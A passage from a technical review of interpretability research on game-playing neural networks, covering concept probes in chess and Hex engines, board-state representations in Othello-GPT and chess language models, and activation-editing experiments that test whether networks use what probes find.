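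The concepts with the highest scores may not matter most to the network. Pálsson and Björnsson tested how much concepts matter by training versions of Stockfish's network on data with every position containing a certain concept removed. Each version then played 9,000 games against a normally trained one. Removing positions where only one side had a queen lowered the network's rating by 31.6 Elo points. The drop was 21.7 points for positions where only one side had a bishop pair and 10 for those where only one side had a pair of knights. The researchers also invented a pointless concept, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, and removing it made no measurable difference.

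Probe accuracy was nearly the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although the bishop pair mattered about twice as much. Across six concepts, the linear probes' accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the loss in Elo. The loss in Elo correlated more strongly with how far a probe's accuracy fell when the network had trained without the concept (0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for small neural networks used as probes). Six concepts are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and training a new network for every concept often takes too much compute.

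Probe scores can also stay the same while a network's play changes. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen skill level. On the same positions, probes for 172 concepts were about as accurate when the network imitated players rated below 1100 as when it imitated players rated 2000 or more. The network apparently keeps its information about these concepts when it imitates beginners, and its moves differ because it uses that information differently or because of something the probes didn't measure.

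### Testing whether a program uses a concept in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of play in an AlphaZero-style program for Hex. Two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, with one trying to connect the top to the bottom and the other the left to the right. Players learn to recognize patterns such as the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

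The researchers chose nine such concepts and generated 2,500 boards for each. On boards without the concept, they scattered the pieces that would have formed it, so that the probe could not detect the concept by counting pieces. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information but removed any meaningful Hex patterns. They scored each concept by subtracting the probe's accuracy on scrambled boards from its accuracy on normal ones. The program's network represented most of the concepts well by this measure.

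They then built boards on which the program would lose unless it used the concept correctly. By the end of training, it could use all the concepts that help to connect pieces. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted moves in a quarter of these tests. Probes also scored lower on dead cells. A wasted move doesn't change the result if the game is already decided, so self-play may do little to teach the program this concept.

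Performance in these tests began to improve before the probe scores did, and the full program with search improved before the policy network alone. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds a concept first and the network learns it later, through training to predict the moves the search selects. They did not check whether the program made mistakes on the same boards where the probe missed the concept. The program could also have passed the connection tests by following a general rule of blocking an opponent who is about to win.

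### Separating concepts from memorized openings

All the chess probes described so far used ordinary games, in which certain concepts often appear in familiar formations. Chess960 shuffles the back-row pieces at the start of the game, which makes memorized openings useless but leaves ideas such as control of the centre intact. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used Chess960 to test a transformer with 270 million parameters. The network plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search but drops towards amateur level in Chess960.

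The researchers took standard positions from an existing collection of 1,500 and had experts label 240 new Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. They fitted probes on standard positions and tested them on both kinds of position. The table shows the results for the most accurate of their three types of probe, a sparse weighted sum fitted to be higher in positions with the concept than in positions without it. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

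| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.2% | 7.1 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |

Lomasov and colleagues found that probe accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points in Chess960, with drops ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 points across all six concepts and three types of probe. Most of what the best probes had learned from standard positions still worked. The paper describes the drop as 10–20%, which is larger than the average it reports, and concludes that the network relies on memorized patterns and not on abstract understanding.

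The drop may not come from the network either. A probe fitted on standard positions can pick up cues that accompany a concept only in standard chess, even if the network represents the concept the same way in both games. The two sets of positions also come from different sources. Probes trained on Chess960 alone were even less accurate for several concepts, which the researchers take as a sign that these positions are harder for the network. But 240 positions are very few for fitting a probe with 1,024 weights, so the lower accuracy may reflect a lack of data.

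Accuracy also declined with depth, from 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 to 50–65% by layer 15, and Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as increasingly alien. The experiment with the 32 numbers is a reason for caution, since the deeper layers may still contain the information in another form. High accuracy as early as layer 2 may also mean that these concepts are easy to read from the board itself, which the study does not control for. Running the same probes on the raw input, for both standard and Chess960 positions, would show how much of the accuracy, and how much of the drop, is due to the positions alone.

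## Recovering the board from networks that see only moves

Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, so researchers who probe it look mainly for the board rather than for concepts such as king safety.

### How Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves

Li and colleagues built Othello-GPT with 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 512 activations per move. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which still uses the network as a test case, gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million computer-generated games in which both sides played random legal moves. Because random moves can't be predicted, the network does best by spreading the probability over all the legal moves and giving none to the rest of the 60 playable tiles.

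Li and colleagues tested the network on new games by checking whether its top prediction was a legal move. It was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version, trained on about 140,000 games between human players, predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

The network could have memorized its training games. To test this, the researchers trained another version on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The new version's error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences that could not have been in its training data. Some of the boards in these games can also arise from other openings, but the network was given only moves, so it could not have memorized boards either. This rules out memorized sequences as the explanation, but it does not show that the network learned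 the rules of the game.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

Li and colleagues then looked for the board in the network's activations, using probes that classify each tile as black, white or empty. Their linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. Their nonlinear probe is a small neural network that computes a set of weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and then combines the results.

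The table shows how often the probes were wrong, from the best layer to the worst. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 53% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

A nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own, so it might have worked out the board from the list of moves without help from Othello-GPT. The untrained network is a control for this. Its random weights preserve some information about the moves, so even a linear probe does much better than always answering "empty". But the nonlinear probe's error rate on the untrained network was about 26%, hardly better than the linear probe's. On the trained network it fell to 1.7%, so training must have made the board much easier to extract.

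The linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, and they did little better than linear probes on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board is "nonlinear in an essential way". This would have been a problem for interpretability research, which often assumes that networks store features as directions, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read a feature.

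### Black and white, or mine and yours

The conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that responded to a certain arrangement of black and white discs on odd-numbered moves and to the same arrangement with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. Relative to the player about to move, the arrangement was always the same. The neuron seemed to respond when one tile was empty, the next tile on the diagonal held an opponent's disc and the one after that held the player's own disc. This arrangement makes a move on the empty tile legal.

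*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used Li and colleagues' network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. This raised the accuracy of linear probes from at most 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that a nonlinear probe reached with the old labels.

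Two moves show why. Black opens with C5, which turns the disc on D5 black, and White replies with C6, which turns it white again. Suppose an activation *m* is +1 when the disc on D5 belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent.

| Position | Colour of D5 | Player to move | Relative label | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Black plays C5 | Black | White | Yours | −1 |
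| After White plays C6 | White | Black | Yours | −1 |

The disc has changed colour, but *m* has stayed the same. A probe for "mine" or "yours" can read *m* directly and is right both times. A probe for black or white whose only input is *m* must give the same answer twice, so it is wrong once.

It would not help to give the linear probe a second activation *t*, equal to +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal and white when they differ. A weighted sum

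αm + βt + b

would have to be positive when *m* and *t* are both +1 and when both are −1. Adding these two cases gives 2b > 0. It would also have to be negative in the two cases where they differ, and adding those gives 2b < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A nonlinear probe has no such difficulty, because it can compute the size of m + t, which is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned something like this.

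The example also explains why the old linear probes scored about 75%. Roughly 47% of tiles are empty, and whether a tile is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that recognized all the empty tiles and guessed the disc colours at random would be right about 73% of the time.

In hindsight, the relative labels suit the task because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players once their colours are swapped. A network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" can therefore use one set of calculations for both. Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that gather information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others that gather it only from the opponent's.

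In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own version of the network and found the same pattern. With black/white labels, their linear probes were right about 75% of the time in every layer. With mine/yours labels, accuracy rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the sixth. Even a single-layer network contained much of the board in mine/yours form.

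Both sets of labels describe the same boards, and a short program can convert one into the other without error. The rules determine what is on every tile but not how a network should encode it. A low score from a linear probe can therefore mean the researcher chose the wrong labels. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

A researcher who tries enough ways of relabelling the board may find one that fits by chance. That is unlikely here because the new labels follow from the rules, a single change raised accuracy by almost 25 points, and the result held in a separately trained network. The labels do not capture all of the structure, though. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that tiles and colours are distinct concepts, a distinction that separate probes for the 64 tiles do not reflect.

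The network might also hold a second copy of the board in some other form. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested this by fitting a linear probe with 99.4% accuracy, removing the directions it used from the activations, and fitting a new probe to what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, which the paper presents as proof that the representation is unique. This is good evidence against a second linear copy, but the test could have missed a nonlinear one. The 33% is also oddly low, since always answering "empty" should be right nearly half the time. It may be the average of the accuracies for the three labels, with each label counted equally.

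### Board state and player skill in chess

Othello-GPT's success might have depended on its very large set of random games, because the version trained on human games gave much worse results. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there were too few human games. He trained two networks on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as the larger of the two collections of human Othello games. One network had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million parameters.

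These networks read a game as text, one character at a time, and predict the next character. The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 games and found that none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn, so the networks were not replaying memorized games.

A chess square has 13 possible states, because it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Karvonen fitted linear probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. The table shows the accuracy of the best probe for each network.

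| Network | State of a square | Player skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

The untrained networks score as high as 75% partly because at least half of the squares are always empty. The gap between trained and untrained networks is clearer in the results for individual types of piece. Karvonen reports these as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a probe misses a piece or predicts one that isn't there. For the current player's bishops, the score was 0.475 in the untrained 16-layer network and 0.998 in the trained one. For empty squares, the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.818 and 0.997.

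Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in using relative labels ("mine" and "yours"), but he fitted separate probes for White's and Black's moves. Within each probe's positions, "mine" always refers to the same colour, so relative labels and black/white labels make the same distinctions. His results therefore do not show which coding the networks use. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used black/white labels for chess and reported accuracy comparable to Karvonen's, and in some cases better. Black/white labels may work well in chess because pieces never change colour, and because white and black pawns move in opposite directions, so swapping the colours changes the rules unless the board is also flipped.

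The second column of the table covers player skill, which the board does not show. Lichess records the players' Elo ratings, but Karvonen's networks were never given them. He fitted a probe to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network. Estimating skill should help a network predict human moves, since weak and strong players choose different moves in the same position.

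Comparison with an untrained network matters even more for skill than for the board. Karvonen first used a probe to predict the rating itself. Its average error of 150 points is less impressive than it looks, because most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900 and a probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215 points. In a further check, the skill probe classified 99.4% of games that began with 20 random moves as the work of weak players. The probe evidently responds to something about the moves, but random openings are so unusual that this result is little help in judging how finely it can distinguish real players.

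### Comparing networks with each other

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) object in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that probes can pick up accidental correlations and do not show how information is arranged across the whole network. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. When trained on all the random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. Training the models on ordinary text first often made them worse at Othello.

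The researchers compared the models with each other instead of fitting probes. They ran two models on the same games, took the activations from each model's final layer, and looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to the other's. In the supervised version of the test, they fitted the mapping on pairs of activations from the same points in 1,000 games. In the unsupervised version, they fitted it without these pairs, by training a separate small network to distinguish mapped activations from real ones and adjusting the mapping until the two were hard to tell apart.

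Yuan and Søgaard measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For the seven pairs of models they report, the similarities ranged from 69.2% to 93.1% with supervision and from 72.6% to 97.2% without it. In the abstract, they report up to 99% for unsupervised grounding, which is higher than any of these similarities, and describe their results as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier studies had provided.

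The results show that different designs learn similar activations, but they are weaker evidence that the activations represent the board, because the test never compares the activations with the board. Two models could match because both represent the move number and the last few moves. Similarities for untrained models would help rule this out, but the paper does not report them. The models in the comparison were also trained on only 20,000 games. When trained on that many random games, they made illegal predictions between 27% and 38% of the time, so whatever they had in common was not a reliable representation of the board. Probes have the weaknesses that Yuan and Søgaard describe, but their predictions can be scored tile by tile against the rules.

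### Floor, ceiling and headroom

An untrained network is a useful baseline, but studies report very different probe accuracies for it. Li and colleagues' linear probes were right about 73% of the time on an untrained network. Nanda and colleagues report only 34–37% for the same design, which is worse than always answering "empty". Their probe may have been poorly fitted, or they may have calculated accuracy differently. Either way, the lower baseline makes a trained network look far more impressive.

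Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, replaces the untrained network with two reference points. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, without using the network at all. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's result is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

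For example, with a floor of 0.80 and a ceiling of 1, a probe that scores 0.90 recovers half the headroom. A probe that scores 0.80 recovers none, so its score is not evidence that the network computes anything beyond the simple inputs.

For Othello, Garg used three sets of simple inputs, each including the one before. The smallest contains only the move number and the tile's position. The next adds whether either player used the tile in the last four moves and how far the tile is from the latest move. The largest also records who placed a disc on the tile and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. That board identifies every empty tile but has the right colour for only about 64% of the discs.

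The table shows the floors for black/white labels and the share of the headroom that Garg's probes recovered. The floors for mine/yours labels are almost the same.

| Simple inputs | Floor | Linear, black/white | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and tile | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Also recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

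These floors come from the most accurate of several types of predictor. In an appendix, Garg repeats the calculation with linear predictors throughout, which is a closer match for a linear probe. The floors for the largest set of inputs are then 0.762 for black/white labels and 0.803 for mine/yours labels. The linear probes scored 0.745 and 0.986, so the results are

Black/white: (0.745 − 0.762) / (1 − 0.762) = −0.017 / 0.238 ≈ −0.07

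Mine/yours: (0.986 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.183 / 0.197 ≈ 0.93

The black/white probe does slightly worse than a predictor based only on who placed each disc, without accounting for flips. Its accuracy of almost 75% is therefore no evidence that the network tracks flips. The mine/yours probe recovers 93% of what the flips add. Garg also fitted probes to the simple inputs with the activations added. This left accuracy unchanged for black/white labels and raised it by 18 points for mine/yours labels.

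Both results came from the same network, so a negative result shows only that this probe, with these labels, did not extract the information, not that the network lacks it. The nonlinear probe's score of 0.45 is also an underestimate, because Garg fitted the probes on only about 4,700 positions per tile. That probe was right 89% of the time, while Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe was right 98.3% of the time, which would recover about nine-tenths of the headroom above a floor of 80%.

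The result depends on the choice of floor, so Garg recommends stating the floor before looking at the probes' scores. Including rough guesses about flips would raise the floor and lower the probes' results. If the floor simulated every flip, it would equal the ceiling and leave no headroom.

This matters for comparing Othello with chess. Karvonen's chess probes and Nanda and colleagues' Othello probes both reached 99.6%, but Nanda argues that the state of a chessboard is much easier to compute, because pieces cannot change colour. A simple record of which piece last moved to each square would probably reproduce much of the board. If so, a floor based on that record would be well above the 75% from untrained networks, and the probes would have less room to improve on it.

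The moves of an Othello game determine the colour of every disc, so the ceiling on a probe's score is exactly 1 and does not have to be estimated. Chess moves also determine the board, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses the exact state after every move to train networks to track the board. If a probe for the board scores below 1, the missing information was in the input, and either the network lost it or the probe failed to find it.

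A game's moves don't fully determine the players' skill, so the best possible score for a skill probe is below 100% and unknown. A strong player can have a bad game, and two players with different ratings can make the same moves. Karvonen's skill probe closes 69% of the gap between the untrained network's 69.3% and a ceiling of 100%, or 82% of the gap if the ceiling is really 95%. Garg faced the same problem with published claims about language models and set the ceiling to 1, which can understate a positive result but not inflate it.

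## Testing whether the network uses what the probe found

A linear probe can read almost every disc from Othello-GPT's activations, but the network might predict moves without using this information. Suppose one activation gives the colour of a disc and the next layer multiplies that activation by zero. A probe would read the colour perfectly, but changing the activation would not affect the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, warn that this could easily happen in practice. With enough activations, some weighted sum will probably match some simple fact about the world, whether or not later layers use it. In *From States to Dynamics*, linear probes on Othello-GPT can tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules, but the researchers did not test whether changing those activations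 changes the moves.

An intervention is a much better test if researchers know what the output should become. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe an earlier experiment on a network trained to continue product reviews. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed one neuron at 0 and positive reviews when they fixed it at 1. People had to judge the results, and nobody could have listed the correct words in advance. In a board game, the rules determine the exact set of legal moves for any arrangement of pieces, including one that has never occurred in a game.

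### A worked example

Suppose Black opens with D6, which turns the disc on D5 black. Black now has D4, D5, D6 and E5. White has only E4 and can play C4, C6 or E6.

A researcher then edits the activations so that the probe reads D4 as white. No game can reach this board, because White always has exactly one disc after Black's first move, but the legal moves are still easy to work out.

| White's move | Real board | D4 changed to white |
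|---|---|---|
| C4 | Legal, encloses D4 | Illegal |
| C6 | Legal, encloses D5 | Legal, encloses D5 |
| E6 | Legal, encloses E5 | Legal, encloses E5 |
| D7 | Illegal | Legal, encloses D5 and D6 |
| F6 | Illegal | Legal, encloses E5 |

If the network uses the edited activations as its board, it should drop C4 from its predicted moves and add D7 and F6. If its predictions stay the same, they include one move that is illegal on the edited board and omit two that are legal. An edit that only damaged the network might make C4 less likely, but would be unlikely to add exactly D7 and F6, neither of which is next to D4.

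### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues made such edits with their nonlinear probe. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations x until its reading matched the altered board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the step size. The derivative gives how L would change if each activation rose slightly, so the step moves every activation in the direction that reduces L.

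One edit is usually not enough. The researchers changed only the activations for the latest move, while those for earlier moves still described the real game, and attention heads in later layers could bring the old information back. In one example, the researchers changed the disc on C4, and the next layer restored its old colour. They therefore edited the activations after each layer from 4 through 8. In the example, the network stopped restoring the old colour after repeated edits.

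Edits worked best when they started at layer 4. Earlier layers do not yet represent the board reliably. When Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the probe's output matched the new board, but the network still predicted moves for the old one. They think too few layers remained for the network to work out the new moves.

To score an edit, they counted the N legal moves on the altered board and took the network's N most probable moves. The error is the number of illegal moves on this list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. They tested 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable in legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. Without an edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. The edits reduced these to 0.12 and 0.06.

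Because the two lists have the same length, each illegal move on the network's list takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases therefore means 60 illegal moves in total, so the network got every move right in at least 94% of cases, and in at least 97% for the unreachable boards. The network cannot have memorized what follows the unreachable boards, since no training game contained them.

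Li and colleagues also edited one tile at a time and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the tiles that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other tiles mattered too. That is plausible for a network that predicts strong players' moves, but we cannot confirm it from the rules.

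### Adding a direction

Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated gradient steps with a single addition at each layer. To make a disc "mine", they added a multiple of their linear probe's weights for "mine" on that tile to the activations.

For example, if a network has only two activations, 1 and −2, and a probe for D4 has weights 0.6 and 0.8, the reading is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1, which stands for "yours". Adding twice the weights to the activations changes them to 2.2 and −0.4. The reading becomes 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 1, which stands for "mine".

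The table shows the average number of errors over 1,000 test cases.

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simpler edit works at least as well, which supports the mine/yours interpretation. The probe's weights also work for changing the network's representation of the board, which accurate readings alone would not guarantee, because the weights could still point partly towards information the network ignores.

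Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could also read whether the latest move flipped a given disc. Subtracting the direction for "flipped" should make the network treat the disc as if it had kept its old colour. Subtracting it reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network's predictions depend on this direction too. The edit was less reliable than changing the disc's colour directly.

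*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* reports almost no errors, even when the researchers changed several tiles at once. However, for each test case they tried every combination of ten strengths per tile, which means 100 attempts when two tiles are changed. Their result shows that suitable strengths exist for almost every position, but not that one fixed strength works for all of them.

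### Removing pieces and changing skill in chess

Karvonen tested his chess networks by deleting a piece. He found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the direction for "my pawn on C2" from the activations. He left the list of moves in the input unchanged. He then drew five moves from the network's predictions and checked whether they were legal without that piece. He repeated this for 5,000 positions.

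Without the edit, 40.5% of the larger network's moves were legal on the altered board, mostly because it kept moving the deleted piece. The edit raised this to 92.0%. For the smaller network, the share rose from 41.0% to 90.4%. When Karvonen chose the best edit strength for each position, about 98% of moves were legal.

This is a weaker test than the one in Othello, because a network that just stopped moving the piece would also do well. Some evidence suggests that the larger network treated the square as empty. After the edit, 92.0% of its moves were legal on the altered board and 85.4% on the real one, so at least 6.6% must have been legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen moving to the vacated square.

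Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the smaller network. Editing only the fifth of its eight layers made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board. Editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than no edit. Editing only the first gave 7.7%, far worse than no edit, so that edit must have disrupted the network's play.

For player skill, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He then added this difference to the networks' activations, or subtracted it from them, while the networks played 5,000 games against Stockfish 16 at its lowest level. The table shows their scores, with a draw counted as half a win.

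| Network and starting position | No edit | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drop in the last column is weak evidence because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, although Karvonen checked that over 98% of moves were still legal. An improvement is harder to explain as damage. The improvement was largest in games that opened with random moves, which fits his suggestion that the networks treat such openings as a sign of weak players and so predict weak moves. The rules cannot be used to determine which moves a more skilled player would have made, so this experiment measures only whether the network's results improve.

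### How edits can mislead

Edits often have side effects. In the example with two activations, the output of a probe for another tile that read only the first activation would also change, from 1 to 2.2. When Karvonen deleted the pawn on C2, the probe's readings of the other pawns became less distinct. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changing other tiles, but it did not clearly reduce the errors.

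The effect of an edit also depends on its strength and direction. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested another chess network and settled on edits half the size of its normalized activations. Smaller edits had little effect, and edits more than five times the size of the activations produced nonsense. Edits based on ordinary linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for those based on sparse autoencoders. Someone who had tried only sparse autoencoders might have concluded that the network made little use of its representation of the board.

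An edit can also fail because the network has the same information elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues suggest that information from earlier layers may survive an edit to a single layer, since each layer adds its output to a running total, and that later layers may compensate for the change. The rules of the game can also explain why an edit has no effect. In Othello, a move that encloses discs along two lines stays legal when an edit breaks one of them, so changing any single tile may make no difference even if the network uses them all.

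An edit may produce the predicted output through activations that no real position would produce. Suppose two activations, plotted as a point, always stay within a distance of 1 from the origin on real positions. If one position gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), copying the second activation from the second position into the first gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention moved activations away from their natural distribution, even when the outputs changed as intended. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), moving a language model's activations in a straight line tended to give predictions that missed the target, while moving them along the curve of its natural activations gave predictions closer to the target.

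Grant and colleagues explain that such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate connections that the network never uses in ordinary operation. For example, a unit might output a − 3 when an activation a is above 3, and zero otherwise. If a always lies between −1 and 1 in real games, the unit is never active. An edit that raises a to 5 would activate the unit, which might happen to make D7 more likely. The prediction would then come true through a mechanism that the network doesn't use in real games. Grant and colleagues built artificial examples in which this happens.

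An accident of this kind is unlikely to explain the Othello results, because it would have to produce the right set of moves for hundreds of different edits, including edits to unreachable boards. It could more easily explain a change in a single number, such as a drop in a value head's output after an edit meant to expose the king. For reachable boards, a researcher could also find a real game that leads to the altered board and compare the network's activations on that game with the edited ones.

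Concepts are harder to edit than discs. Any combination of black, white and empty tiles has a definite set of legal moves, so a researcher can change one tile without changing the others. When concepts are entangled, such as the queen shielding its king in McGrath and colleagues' example, changing one alone might describe a position that can't exist, and the rules would then give no correct output to compare with the network's.

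### What a successful edit leaves open

A successful edit shows that the changed activations affect the moves as the interpretation predicts, but not that the probe's direction is the only one that would work. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on a mixture of standard Othello and other games, including one in which enclosed discs disappear instead of changing colour. Edits using probes fitted to one game worked nearly as well in the other as edits using that game's own probes. The probe directions for standard Othello and the disappearing-disc variant had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. A push along a direction with that similarity still moves the reading of the game's own probe about two-thirds as far, so a strong edit can succeed with an imprecise direction. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once and acknowledge that this may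 be more than necessary.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model causally complete if it fully determines the network's output. A world model has a weaker causal role if it determines some aspect of the output, as the neuron for positive and negative reviews did. The edits to Othello-GPT show that its internal board has this weaker role for legal moves. They do not show how the network computes moves from that board, or whether it also uses information that doesn't pass through it.

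Nanda and colleagues found signs of such a bypass. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Yet when they edited 1,000 positions from the second half of games, the average error fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The board therefore affects the final prediction even late in the game, but the network may have another way to find many of the same moves.

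## Testing whether the network has learned the game or many shortcuts

Probes accurately read the board state from Othello-GPT's activations, and editing that state changes the network's moves as the rules of Othello predict. We would expect both results if the network had learned a single coherent model of the game, but also if it had learned hundreds of local rules, each about a few tiles, that together usually give the right answer. Unfamiliar positions could help distinguish these possibilities, because a coherent model should still work there, while a collection of local rules could fail wherever no rule applies or several conflict.

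The network's design makes it plausible that it uses local rules. A program that replays a game handles one move at a time, because whether a disc flips depends on earlier flips. Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it can't replay them one move at a time. It has to compute much of the board in parallel, before it has computed the colours of all the discs involved.

### Evidence for local rules

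A 2024 analysis concluded that Othello-GPT is probably a collection of independent heuristics, or rules of thumb, although the researchers could not rule out that it also uses one compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* gives an example from that analysis, a neuron in the second layer that follows roughly this rule:

If the latest move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the player who made that move.

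The rule is right when the move encloses the discs on B4 and C4, but it doesn't check their colours. Suppose B4 already belonged to the player who moved and C4 belonged to the opponent. The new disc is then next to one of its own colour, so nothing in that row flips, and the rule is wrong about C4. In the 2024 analysis, later layers usually corrected such mistakes.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* searched for rules systematically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, the questions might be whether C1 is empty, whether D2 holds an opponent's disc and whether E3 holds one of the player's own. If all three answers are yes, a move on C1 is legal along that diagonal, and the tree might predict an activation of 2 rather than 0.

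The researchers fitted the trees on 6,000 games. Each question was about the contents of a tile, the latest move, or which discs that move flipped. To keep the rules short, they allowed at most four questions in a row. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). When the researchers replaced neurons like these with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

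They also tested individual rules. For each tile, they chose two patterns that each make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero and measured the effect in positions where only that pattern made the move legal. As a control, they measured the effect of the same change in positions where only the other pattern made the move legal. The table shows the results for the 48 tiles outside the middle of the board.

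| Effect on the legal move | Pattern the neurons detect | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

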